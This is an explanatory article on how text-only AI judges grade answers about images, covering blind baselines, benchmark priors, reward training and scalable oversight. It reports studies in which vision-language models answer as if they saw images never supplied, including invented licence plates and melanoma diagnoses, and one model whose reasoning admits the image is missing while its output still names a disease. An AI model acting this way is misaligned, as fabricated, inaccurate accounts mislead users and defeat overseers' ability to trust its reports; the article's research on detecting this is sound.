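# Judging multimodal AI outputs without access to the image

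## Judging answers about an image without seeing it

AI models now answer questions about photographs, charts, medical scans, recordings and film. A second AI model often judges whether the answers are right, and in many cases it accepts only text. This *text-only judge* reads the question and the answer, perhaps with a written description of the picture, and returns a score, but it cannot check the answer against the picture itself. The same difficulty arises with other *modalities* (kinds of input), such as video and sound, though most of the research deals with still images.

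*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a photograph of several people standing around a black sport utility vehicle in an underground garage, trying to fit their luggage into it. Suppose a model receives this photograph and the question "Where are these people and what are they doing?" It could correctly answer that they are loading a car in an underground garage, or incorrectly place them in the driveway of a house. It could also add that they are leaving for the airport, which even a careful person looking at the photograph could not confirm, because luggage does not show a destination.

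### Models, judges and rewards

The model that answers is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Liu and colleagues built an early one, LLaVA, from an existing image encoder and an existing language model. The encoder g turns the image X into a grid of numerical features, Z = g(X). A linear layer then multiplies these features by a matrix W, giving vectors H = WZ of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model writes its answer from both sets of vectors. A language model without such an encoder cannot take an image as input.

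Most of the vision-language model outputs that judges grade come from two tasks. In captioning, the model writes a description of the image, called a *caption*. In *visual question answering* (VQA), it answers a written question about the image. A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to grade such outputs. It may score one response, often on a scale from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. *MJ1* (2026) defines the task in the second way.

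Developers can also turn the judge's score into a *reward*, the number that training pushes a model to raise. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several responses to the same image and question, each response i receives one number rᵢ, and training uses that number relative to the group:

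Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Responses with a positive Aᵢ become more likely, and responses with a negative Aᵢ become less likely. If a judge gives the driveway answer an 8 and the garage answer a 6, training pushes the model towards the driveway answer.

### What a judge can work out from text

Let X be the image, Q the question, R the response, and E whatever text the judge receives in place of X. A *sighted* judge receives the image and computes a verdict V = J(X, Q, R), while a text-only judge computes V = J(Q, R, E). The image can therefore affect a text-only judge's verdict only through the information about it in R and E.

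If E is empty or the same for both images, a text-only judge cannot distinguish a photograph of people loading a car in a garage from one of people loading a car in a driveway. It must give the response "they are loading a car in the driveway" the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them. Let p be the probability that R is correct given Q, R and E. The best text-only judge accepts R when p is above one half and rejects it otherwise, which makes it right with probability max(p, 1 − p). A useful E therefore moves p close to 0 or 1. With an empty E, p depends only on wording and general knowledge. The *language prior*, meaning the probability of each answer given the wording of the question, probably favours the driveway, since that seems the likelier place to load a car. A judge that follows this prior will mark down the correct answer when the photograph shows the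 garage.

A correct answer may also be ungrounded. A claim is *grounded* when the image supports it and the claim is based on that support. A model that never received the photograph could correctly guess "a garage", and a judge with only Q and R cannot tell this guess from an answer based on the image.

### What can take the image's place

In the simplest arrangement, E is empty and the judge has only the question and the response. It can still check whether the response addresses the question, contradicts itself or conflicts with general knowledge. Sometimes the question alone reveals the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The question alone does not help with the photograph of the SUV, because the garage, the driveway and the airport are equally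 plausible answers.

A judge can instead receive a *reference*, a human-made or trusted answer to compare with the response. *HopChain* (2026) uses a training reward of 1 if the model's output is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 if it is not. The model being trained receives the image, but the reward does not use it. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) includes a judge that receives the question, the answer that the image supports and the model's answer. With "an underground garage" as its reference, a text-only judge can accept the garage and reject the driveway by comparing two phrases, but it learns nothing about the airport. Whoever writes the reference has to look at the image in the judge's place. References suit short answers better than captions, since no single reference caption lists everything that a correct caption might mention.

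A written description gives the judge more evidence. For the SUV photograph, Liu and colleagues had five human captions, which mention an underground parking area and a public garage, and a list of objects with their positions. An entry such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]" gives the edges of a box around the object as fractions of the picture's width and height. A judge with these texts can reject the driveway with some confidence. But if the response says that one of the people wears glasses, the judge can't tell from the captions whether that is true, though anyone with the photograph could easily check.

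So a claim may be uncheckable because the photograph doesn't settle it or because E leaves it out. Sighted judges already face claims of the first kind, like the one about the airport. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) includes a judge prompt with an instruction to treat claims with caution if the image cannot verify them, and a prompt in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the label "partially grounded" for responses that mix supported claims with generic or unverifiable ones. A text-only judge told to use the same caution would also have to be wary of the claim about the glasses, even though the glasses may be plainly visible in the photograph.

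The stand-in text can also come from models that do receive the image. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) have two vision-language models that disagree about an answer *debate* in front of a text-only judge. In a variant called *consultancy*, a single model argues its case and the judge questions it. In the debates, E consists of an image description from each model plus the transcript. One model might mention a low concrete ceiling and the other a front lawn. The judge gets more detail than a short caption would offer, but all of it comes from models defending an answer.

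A judge may also receive the image but give a verdict that does not depend on it, which looks from outside like ordinary sighted judging. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, call such a judge *image-blind*. They test for one by editing the image so that the truth of a fixed text flips, then checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. For the SUV, one would turn the garage into a driveway, keep the words "in an underground garage", and compare the scores. An unchanged score suggests that the judge is image-blind, but it may also mean that the judge uses images in general and missed this particular edit. Their paper sets out to measure this complication.

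Making no use of the image is the extreme case, and judges that use it only partly are easier to find. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by under 5% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges. They add that in curated pairs of answers the visually correct one is usually also the more fluent one, so a small gain may reflect the benchmark as much as the judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the image, question and answer fixed and added only a plausible explanation. Across 14 judges that all received the image, the average share of wrong answers rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7%.

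### Why use a judge that cannot see

The practice began largely out of necessity, because when Liu and colleagues needed a way to grade LLaVA in early 2023, the strongest language models available to them, ChatGPT and GPT-4, accepted only text. They wrote three questions for each of 30 photographs. LLaVA answered from the photograph, and GPT-4 answered from captions and object boxes. The team treated GPT-4's answers as an approximate upper bound. Then GPT-4, still without the photograph, received the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LLaVA reached 85.1% of GPT-4's score.

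That figure is hard to interpret. LLaVA was graded against answers written by the same model that served as judge, and the judge had no basis for crediting LLaVA with correct details that the captions omit.

Judges that could see the image also had trouble matching human grades at first. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had vision-language models grade responses from 1 to 5 and measured how well their grades correlated with human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.490 for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 0.304 for Gemini, and between 0.170 and 0.225 for the three other judges in the main comparison. The correlations were low partly because several models gave nearly every response about a 4. The models did better at picking the preferable of two responses, where GPT-4V agreed with people 77.3% of the time, excluding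 ties. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human ratings, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution, but a team choosing a judge in 2024 had good reason to doubt that adding the image would improve accuracy.

Sighted judges have improved since but still trail people. On a newer test, Multimodal RewardBench 2, Khanbayov and Kurban put the strongest model at 75 to 80% and people above 90%. Text-only judges also remain in use because they are cheaper to run without a picture to process, and a team can reuse one that already works for text. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted the judge for their vision-language models from OLMo 3, a project on language models. They used a sighted judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, for the benchmarks that call for one and the text-only Qwen3-32B for the rest.

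### What the verdicts decide

Benchmark scores are the most visible product of judging answers without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests whether models use images by asking questions that a text-only model should be unable to solve. A text-only model, Qwen3-14B, marked the answers. It didn't need the images because it only had to compare each response with a stored answer. The published score therefore depends on the stored answers and on how well Qwen3-14B handles correct responses in unexpected words.

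Text-only models also help filter training data. To assemble 600,000 examples for training their Vero models, Sarch and colleagues used a model that could see the images to remove ambiguous or irrelevant questions. A text-only model then rewrote the stored answers in a standard form that a program could check, and the researchers dropped any that could not be converted. This cleaning raised results by 2.1 points on knowledge and recognition questions but had almost no effect on charts and science.

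A judge's errors can do the most damage in the reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Most of Vero's rewards come from simple programs that compare numbers, letters or positions. Such programs can't grade captions and open-ended answers, so Qwen3-32B supplies all or part of the accuracy score for five of the six datasets in that category, about 83,000 of the 600,000 examples. It grades the response from 1 to 10 against an optional reference. Accuracy makes up 80% of the total reward and correct formatting 20%, before a penalty for excessive length. One request in this category asks for a short, upbeat caption to post on Twitter, and the stored answer praises a "stunning blend of modern elegance and rustic charm". A text-only judge can use that answer to tell whether another caption is equally upbeat, but has very little information about whether it fits the picture.

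Khanbayov and Kurban also list selecting outputs among the jobs that model judges now do. They point out that when the same judge filters what reaches users and what trains the next model, its mistakes spread and compound.

### An overseer who cannot perceive the evidence

Judging answers about an image without seeing it also serves as a small model of the problem studied in *scalable oversight*, which is how a weaker or less informed supervisor can reliably supervise a stronger system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) explains that if developers are to keep training models with human feedback, that feedback has to stay accurate as the models reach and then pass expert level.

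Perception is one area where a supervisor can fall short. Someone responsible for a system that monitors thousands of hours of camera footage will mostly read the system's reports. Some sensor data would mean nothing to a person who looked at it or listened to it. The supervisor then has to grade a report about data that only the AI system perceives, using Q, R and whatever E is available.

An experimenter can test this kind of judging cheaply with a photograph whose contents are known. Models that can see the photograph report on it to a language model that can't, and the experimenter counts how many of the language model's verdicts are right. Kenton and colleagues likewise used language models in place of human judges, to save money and run more experiments.

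It is debatable whether withholding data is the right way to handicap a judge. Kenton and colleagues call the handicap artificial when the judge's only disadvantage is a missing text. They expect the gap between people and very capable AI to lie largely in mathematics, logic, creativity and knowledge, and they gave the judge the image in their own experiments with images. Adhikari and Lapata chose a text-only judge to mimic a lack of expertise in visual tasks, which treats missing data as if it were missing skill. The handicap fits footage nobody will watch or signals nobody can read, because the missing data is the whole difficulty. It fits less well for a radiology scan that the overseer can see but not interpret. A judge who lacks skill can still check a long argument step by step, but a judge without the photograph cannot verify by reasoning that the ceiling is concrete. That judge can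 only ask whether the statement agrees with the model's other statements and what incentive the model had to make it.

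## How often the question alone gives the answer

A text-only judge that receives nothing in place of the image has to rely on the language prior, so its verdicts are only as accurate as that prior. Researchers have measured the prior since 2015, mostly to check their benchmarks, by withholding the image from a model and counting how many visual questions it still answers correctly. This accuracy is called the *question-only baseline*, or blind baseline, and it can be very high. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "yes" was the right answer to 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" in a widely used dataset.

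### The ceiling on blind answers

A model without the image can't adjust its answer to what the image shows. Suppose people ask "What color is the banana?" about many photographs, and the banana is yellow in 80% of them, green in 15% and brown in 5%. A model that always answers "yellow" without seeing the photographs is right 80% of the time. Sometimes answering "green" would lower its accuracy, because that answer is right only 15% of the time.

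In general, let P(a | q) be the share of images on which a is the correct answer, among all the images that people might ask question q about. The best blind accuracy on q is the largest of these shares. Over a whole test, the ceiling is the average of those largest shares:

C = Σ_q P(q) · max_a P(a | q)

Here P(q) is the share of the test made up of question q. A trained question-only model normally scores below C because it has to estimate the shares from limited data. Its accuracy is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much the text reveals about the answer.

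Goyal and colleagues found that "no" was the answer to 69% of questions beginning "Is the man standing". On a test split evenly between these and the clock questions, a guesser that read only the opening words could score 83.5%. A guesser that read the whole question could do at least as well, and might do better. In a multiple-choice test, it could also read the options.

### What a judge with only the prior rewards

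If a judge sees only the same question and the response "green", its best estimate of the probability that the response is correct is P(green | question), or 0.15. For "yellow", it is 0.80. The judge therefore ranks answers by how typical they are.

Consider a model that always sees correctly. It says "yellow" on 80% of the images and earns 0.80 each time, "green" on 15% and earns 0.15, and "brown" on 5% and earns 0.05. Its mean blind score is

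0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665

A model that always says "yellow" gets an average score of 0.80 from the judge, which matches its actual accuracy of 80%. But the judge's average for a model that never makes a mistake is about a third too low.

The guesser scores at least as high as the accurate model whatever the shares are. The accurate model's average score is the sum of the squared shares, Σ_a P(a | q)², and the guesser's score is the largest share. Each squared share is at most that share multiplied by the largest one, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum cannot exceed the largest share. The two scores are equal only when all the possible answers are equally common. If half the bananas were yellow and half green, both models would score 0.5. Making the answers equally common stops the judge from favouring the guesser, but the judge still can't tell which model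 can see the image.

A judge that only accepts or rejects has the same problem. It would accept "yellow" and reject everything else, so the guesser would pass every time and the accurate model would pass 80% of the time. Its verdicts on either model would be correct for 80% of the images. Someone who measured the judge's accuracy on this test could easily mistake 80% for competence, even though the judge relies only on the usual colour of bananas.

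Knowledge about the model being judged could help. Suppose the judge knows that this model names the right colour 90% of the time, whatever the colour, and splits its errors evenly between the other two. Then a "green" from this model is correct with probability 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.0425), or about 0.76, and the judge should believe it. A "brown" from the same model would still be slightly more likely wrong than right, so typicality still affects the score. To know the 90%, someone must have compared the model's earlier answers with the images.

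### Early measurements

The banana question comes from *VQA*, by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), which introduced visual question answering in its current form. They collected three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs, asking for questions that would stump a smart robot and that needed the image to answer. Ten people then answered each question, and a model's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it.

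A model that read only the question scored 48.76% on the open-ended version of the task. A model that received only the image scored 28.13%, slightly below the 29.66% from answering "yes" to every question. The strongest model with both inputs reached 57.75%, about seven points above its own question-only version. Adding the image to a simpler model lowered accuracy on "how many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%, but raised it on questions beginning "What is" from 23.57% to 34.28%.

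Goyal and colleagues attribute part of this to how the questions were collected. People wrote them while looking at the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would be correct 87% of the time. Other patterns probably reflect what people photograph and ask about. For example, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many".

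Multiple-choice options can give away even more. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a simple network on Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%. Given only the options, the network scored 52.9%, having learned to tell the correct options from the wrong ones, which people had written for each question. Adding the question raised the score to 58.5%, and adding the image raised it to 67.1%, the best result on the dataset at the time. People scored 96.0%.

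Part of what the network had learned was specific to Visual7W. When Jabri and colleagues trained the version that used questions and options on the VQA data and tested it on Visual7W, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. That is still well above chance, so some of what it learned from VQA carried over.

### People guessing without the image

People can also answer from the question alone, but they do worse than models trained on the same data. In the VQA study, people who saw only the question matched the accepted answer 40.81% of the time, about eight points below the question-only model. They were right on 67.60% of yes/no questions but only 21.22% of questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number. With the photograph, people scored 83.30% overall.

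Accuracy rose to 57.47% when people read a human-written caption instead of seeing the photograph, though this was measured on a smaller set of 3,000 questions. That is about two fifths of the way from their accuracy with the question alone to their accuracy with the photograph. The caption helped least with yes/no questions and most with open ones, where accuracy roughly doubled to 44.41%. Many questions were about details that the captions left out.

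The difference between people and models was larger on DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a model that ignored the photographs, and it reached 17.15% accuracy, compared with 19.43% for the model with vision. People reached 50.20% when they could see the photographs and less than 8% when they had to guess without them. The paper's text gives 7.86% for guessing, but its results table gives 7.34% and assigns 7.86% to an earlier model, so the lower figure is probably correct.

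Common sense seems to help less here than familiarity with the dataset. A person can guess that a bed has a pillow on it, but the trained model has also learned which objects these question writers liked to ask about and which words they used for them. A human judge who has never seen the dataset would therefore also favour typical answers, but with a rougher idea of what is typical.

### Giving each question a second image

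Lowering the ceiling means making the largest P(a | q) smaller, so the answers have to vary for each question. Goyal and colleagues point out that making answers equally common across the whole dataset isn't enough, because a model can still learn which answers go with which wording.

To build VQA v2, Goyal et al. (2017) showed workers 24 similar photographs for each photograph, question and answer in the original VQA dataset. The workers had to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A model without access to the images gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original.

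A question-only model trained on the old data scored 48.21% on the old test and 41.40% on the new one. Training on the new data raised its score on the new test to 43.01%. The strongest model with access to the images fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, then recovered to 59.14% after the same change in training data. So models that could see the images had also been relying on the prior, but more balanced training data restored most of their lost accuracy.

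The repair was incomplete, partly for practical reasons. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 photographs was suitable. In one of the researchers' examples, it was hard to find a similar photograph with a banana that wasn't yellow. They doubted that a longer search would bring the figure to zero, because the collection may have no photograph where the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes".

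Hudson and Manning (2019) add in *GQA* that the pairing did little for open questions, whose answers remained largely unbalanced. For their own dataset, they used a program to generate 22 million questions from detailed annotations of the objects in each photograph, then discarded all but 1.7 million to make the answers within each group of questions more even. A blind model still reached 42.1%, against 54.1% for strong sighted models and 89.3% for people. Some of the blind model's score is unavoidable, because many GQA questions offer two options in the wording, such as "red or green?", and a guess is right half the time.

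### Changing the answers between training and test

Another fix keeps the same questions but makes the common answers differ between training and test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) did this with VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors), introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped the VQA questions by their opening words and correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fell into one group if both answers were "white". They then put each group entirely into training or entirely into the test. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

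The researchers compared a question-only model with MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, on the original and re-split datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Question only | MCB, with the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | 48.23 | 60.97 | 12.74 |
| VQA v2 | 43.01 | 59.71 | 16.70 |
| VQA-CP v1 | 20.16 | 34.39 | 14.23 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 15.95 | 36.33 | 20.38 |

*An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern with newer models. A question-only model scored 45.09% on VQA v2 and 21.37% on VQA-CP v2, a fall of about 24 points. The five models that also received the image fell by between 22 and 25 points. If those models had been relying on the image, a change in how common the answers were should have lowered their scores far less.

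VQA-CP does not necessarily lower the best score possible from the question alone, since someone who knew that skiing was the usual answer in the test could still guess well. It makes the training data a bad guide to the test, which lowers the score of a model that learned the old pattern. Hudson and Manning think this may be unfair, since an educated guess is reasonable when there is no other information. The mismatch seems realistic for testing a text-only judge, though, because the judge's expectations come from general text and may not fit the images. If the photographs came from a plantation that picks its bananas green, for example, a judge that expected yellow bananas would doubt the correct answers about their color.

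Researchers who build the scenes themselves can randomise the answers from the start. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) tested two sets of questions about simulated rooms. In one set, objects were arranged at random, and a language-only model scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer. The full model scored at least 88%. The other set relied only on filtering out easy questions, and a language-only model scored 48.8% on it, against 64.0% with vision. Half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were "grey", so a model could score at least 0.5 on that question without vision. The paper recommends reporting scores for each input on its own with every new result, because comparison with random guessing hides this kind of regularity.

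### Removing questions that text-only models can answer

The repairs so far deal mainly with patterns in a dataset, but large language models can also use knowledge from outside it. One question in MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images, asks for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection shown in a figure. A text-only model replied that it could not see the image, then chose the correct option because only that option listed the stages in the order given in biology textbooks.

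To build *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed questions that models could answer without the image. Four text-only models each tried every question ten times, and the researchers dropped a question if at least three of the models each got it right more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and removed 70 more questions during human review. A second version of the test shows the question only inside a screenshot.

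Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points compared with the original MMMU, mostly because of changes other than the filter. GPT-4o, for example, went from 69.1% on the original to 64.7% on the filtered questions with the usual four options. Its score fell to 54.0% with the extra options and 49.7% with screenshots. Extra options make lucky guesses rarer, but they also give a model that uses the image more chances to go wrong. The filter also depends on which questions four models from 2024 could answer from text alone, so a stronger text-only model could probably answer some of those that remain.

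### Changing the wording

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* varies how much the question reveals about the answer while keeping the image the same. For each of 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions. Three drew on the original question to different degrees, and the last came from the image alone. All eleven models tested did worst on the last kind. Phi-4 Multimodal, for instance, scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on those written from the image alone.

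A low score there could mean that the questions were harder or that the stored answers were wrong. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers to the questions written from the image alone, compared with 11.7% to 21.9% for the other three kinds. Withholding the images gives more direct evidence. Without them, the scores of six smaller open models fell to between 1% and 9%, and on the original questions they fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. The paper concludes that textual priors cannot answer these questions. The result shows that these six models could guess few answers from the text, but the test did not include larger models, which know more, and none of the six had a chance to learn the patterns in the benchmark's answers.

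### Training on the test set to find the shortcuts

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) address that last gap in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They recommend that designers train a text-only model on a benchmark before releasing it, to find out what a model could learn from the wording. They split the test questions into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, which is the blind judge's score from the banana example.

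A model can be trained on a benchmark's questions and answers without the images or videos. The gain over its score before training shows what it learned from the benchmark rather than what it already knew. This training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which asks about space and distance in videos, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which tests vision with questions built from templates. Some of the patterns behind such gains are simple. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench had the answer "2".

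On MMMU, by contrast, training lowered the score by 0.7 points, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training. A text-only judge could use that kind of knowledge on any benchmark, but it could exploit the patterns in VSI-Bench only after seeing some of that benchmark's answers or similar training data.

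An ordinary blind test can miss the second kind of shortcut. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, about what random guessing among four options would give. MMStar's designers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. After training, the model's score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 points on MMStar.

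The researchers also used their findings to prune VSI-Bench. They wrote rules by hand that removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, mainly those whose answers were close to the typical one. For a video model that had trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while the score with vision fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but stayed at 12.4 when they removed the same number of questions at random. Among the models they tested, the gap grew this clearly only for the two with the highest initial blind scores.

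Pruning also changes what the test covers. The rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the pruned set separately instead of replacing the original. They let the designer decide whether to rewrite each flagged question, vary the answers or accept the bias. Dishwashers, for example, hardly differ in size, so a designer can drop the questions about them or look for unusual dishwashers.

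## Models that describe images they were never given

A question-only baseline counts correct answers, usually a word or a letter, but a text-only judge also reads the rest of the model's response. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading vision-language models questions about images without attaching the images. Most of the time, the models described the missing image and answered from that description.

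The researchers call such a response a *mirage*. They distinguish it from a hallucination, which is an invented detail within a valid setting, such as an extra person in a photograph the model did receive. A mirage may contain no errors. For example, a model that was given no photograph will usually be right if it writes that the banana in the picture is yellow.

### The Phantom-0 test

The test, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams, licence plates and paintings. Asadi and colleagues sent each question with no image, no instructions and no hint that something was missing. GPT-5 then read each response and flagged it if it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every unflagged response counted as a mirage. GPT-5 could judge the responses from text alone because the researchers knew there was no image.

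The models, which were from late 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and the size of a crowd as exactly 98. Asked about tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and mentioned its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and mentioned its branching fibres. Either answer would look like competent pathology to a judge who read it alone.

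The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Adding a line that listed one attachment also raised the rates, even in the chat apps, where models otherwise noticed the missing image more often than through the developer interface.

The 60% figure may be somewhat high. Some questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, make sense without a picture, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to them. Such instructions raise the rate. GPT-5 also graded answers only on whether they included a caveat, so it would have counted a bare "Mars" as a mirage even though that answer describes nothing.

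### Imagined diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests why models may report disease in images they never received. People collect and ask about images because there is something to see in them, so the most likely image for a medical question shows a disease, and a model that answers as if it had received that image will report one. This is plausible, but Asadi and colleagues ran the experiment on one model, and their prompt asked for a diagnosis, which probably made "normal" a less likely answer.

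The description of the patient also affects the diagnosis. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave a similar prompt to three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sometimes added a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." The models filled in a form where they could leave the diagnosis blank. Claude never named a disease without the added sentence, but with it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of its responses about the chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man. Gemini rarely named a disease.

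These rates cannot be compared with those from Phantom-0, because the form may have made models more likely to leave the diagnosis empty. But they show that the newer models can decline and that small changes in wording can stop them from doing so.

Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men. A text-only judge with medical knowledge would therefore find the diagnosis plausible, because it relies on the same prior as the model. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named melanoma. A judge that read only the reasoning would count those responses as refusals, even though software reading the diagnosis field would receive a melanoma diagnosis.

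### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy remains without the images. They define the *mirage score* as

S = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, two of which use video. The models' average scores were 70 to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical ones were at the upper end.

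The mirage score is not adjusted for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has 430 yes/no questions in the version used. A model that scored 75% with the images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even if the questions contained no clues. In the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt also told the model to select exactly one answer. A model that followed this instruction could not decline to answer, so a high score there reflects the benchmark more than any tendency to invent images.

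The researchers report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts for three of the benchmarks do not fully support this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly (32.1%) without the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

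MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer in 2024, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without images. Random choice among the four options would give 25%, so chance does not fully explain the score.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers. On the held-out test, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

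Unlike the radiologists, the language model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style. As in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, who trained a text-only model on benchmark questions, its score shows how much the wording and the answer options reveal, and is little evidence of who reads X-rays better. The model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its earlier training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

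The model also explained its answers. Asadi and colleagues describe these explanations as comparable to the benchmark's own and sometimes indistinguishable from them. This seems to be their own assessment, since their methods include no test of whether radiologists or other readers could tell the two apart. Still, a text-only judge that scores explanations for clarity and medical sense could easily give full marks to a model that cannot receive an X-ray.

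### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 and the same questions for both. The guessing prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for the model's best guess with a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with this prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the guessing prompt did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five, and the same in two.

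The researchers infer that the model behaves differently depending on whether the prompt mentions the missing image. If it does, the model answers cautiously from what is evident in the question. If it doesn't, the model writes as if it had the image and also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which is consistent with familiar wording bringing out patterns learned in training. A note about a removed image may make the prompt look less like the benchmark.

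Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for two separate mechanisms is indirect. The guessing prompt also differed in asking for a reason, and they did not test that change separately. Whatever the mechanism, a designer who only asks models to guess will probably miss some questions that the models can answer without the image.

### Removing the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning procedure called B-Clean. The researcher first runs every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images, neither mentioning that they are missing nor asking the models to guess. The researcher then drops any question that at least one model answers correctly. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and removes the questions it can answer. Finally, the researcher compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

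With three models and without the optional step, B-Clean kept 240 of 1,042 questions on MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Much of this removal could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a five-option benchmark even if its text contained no clues.

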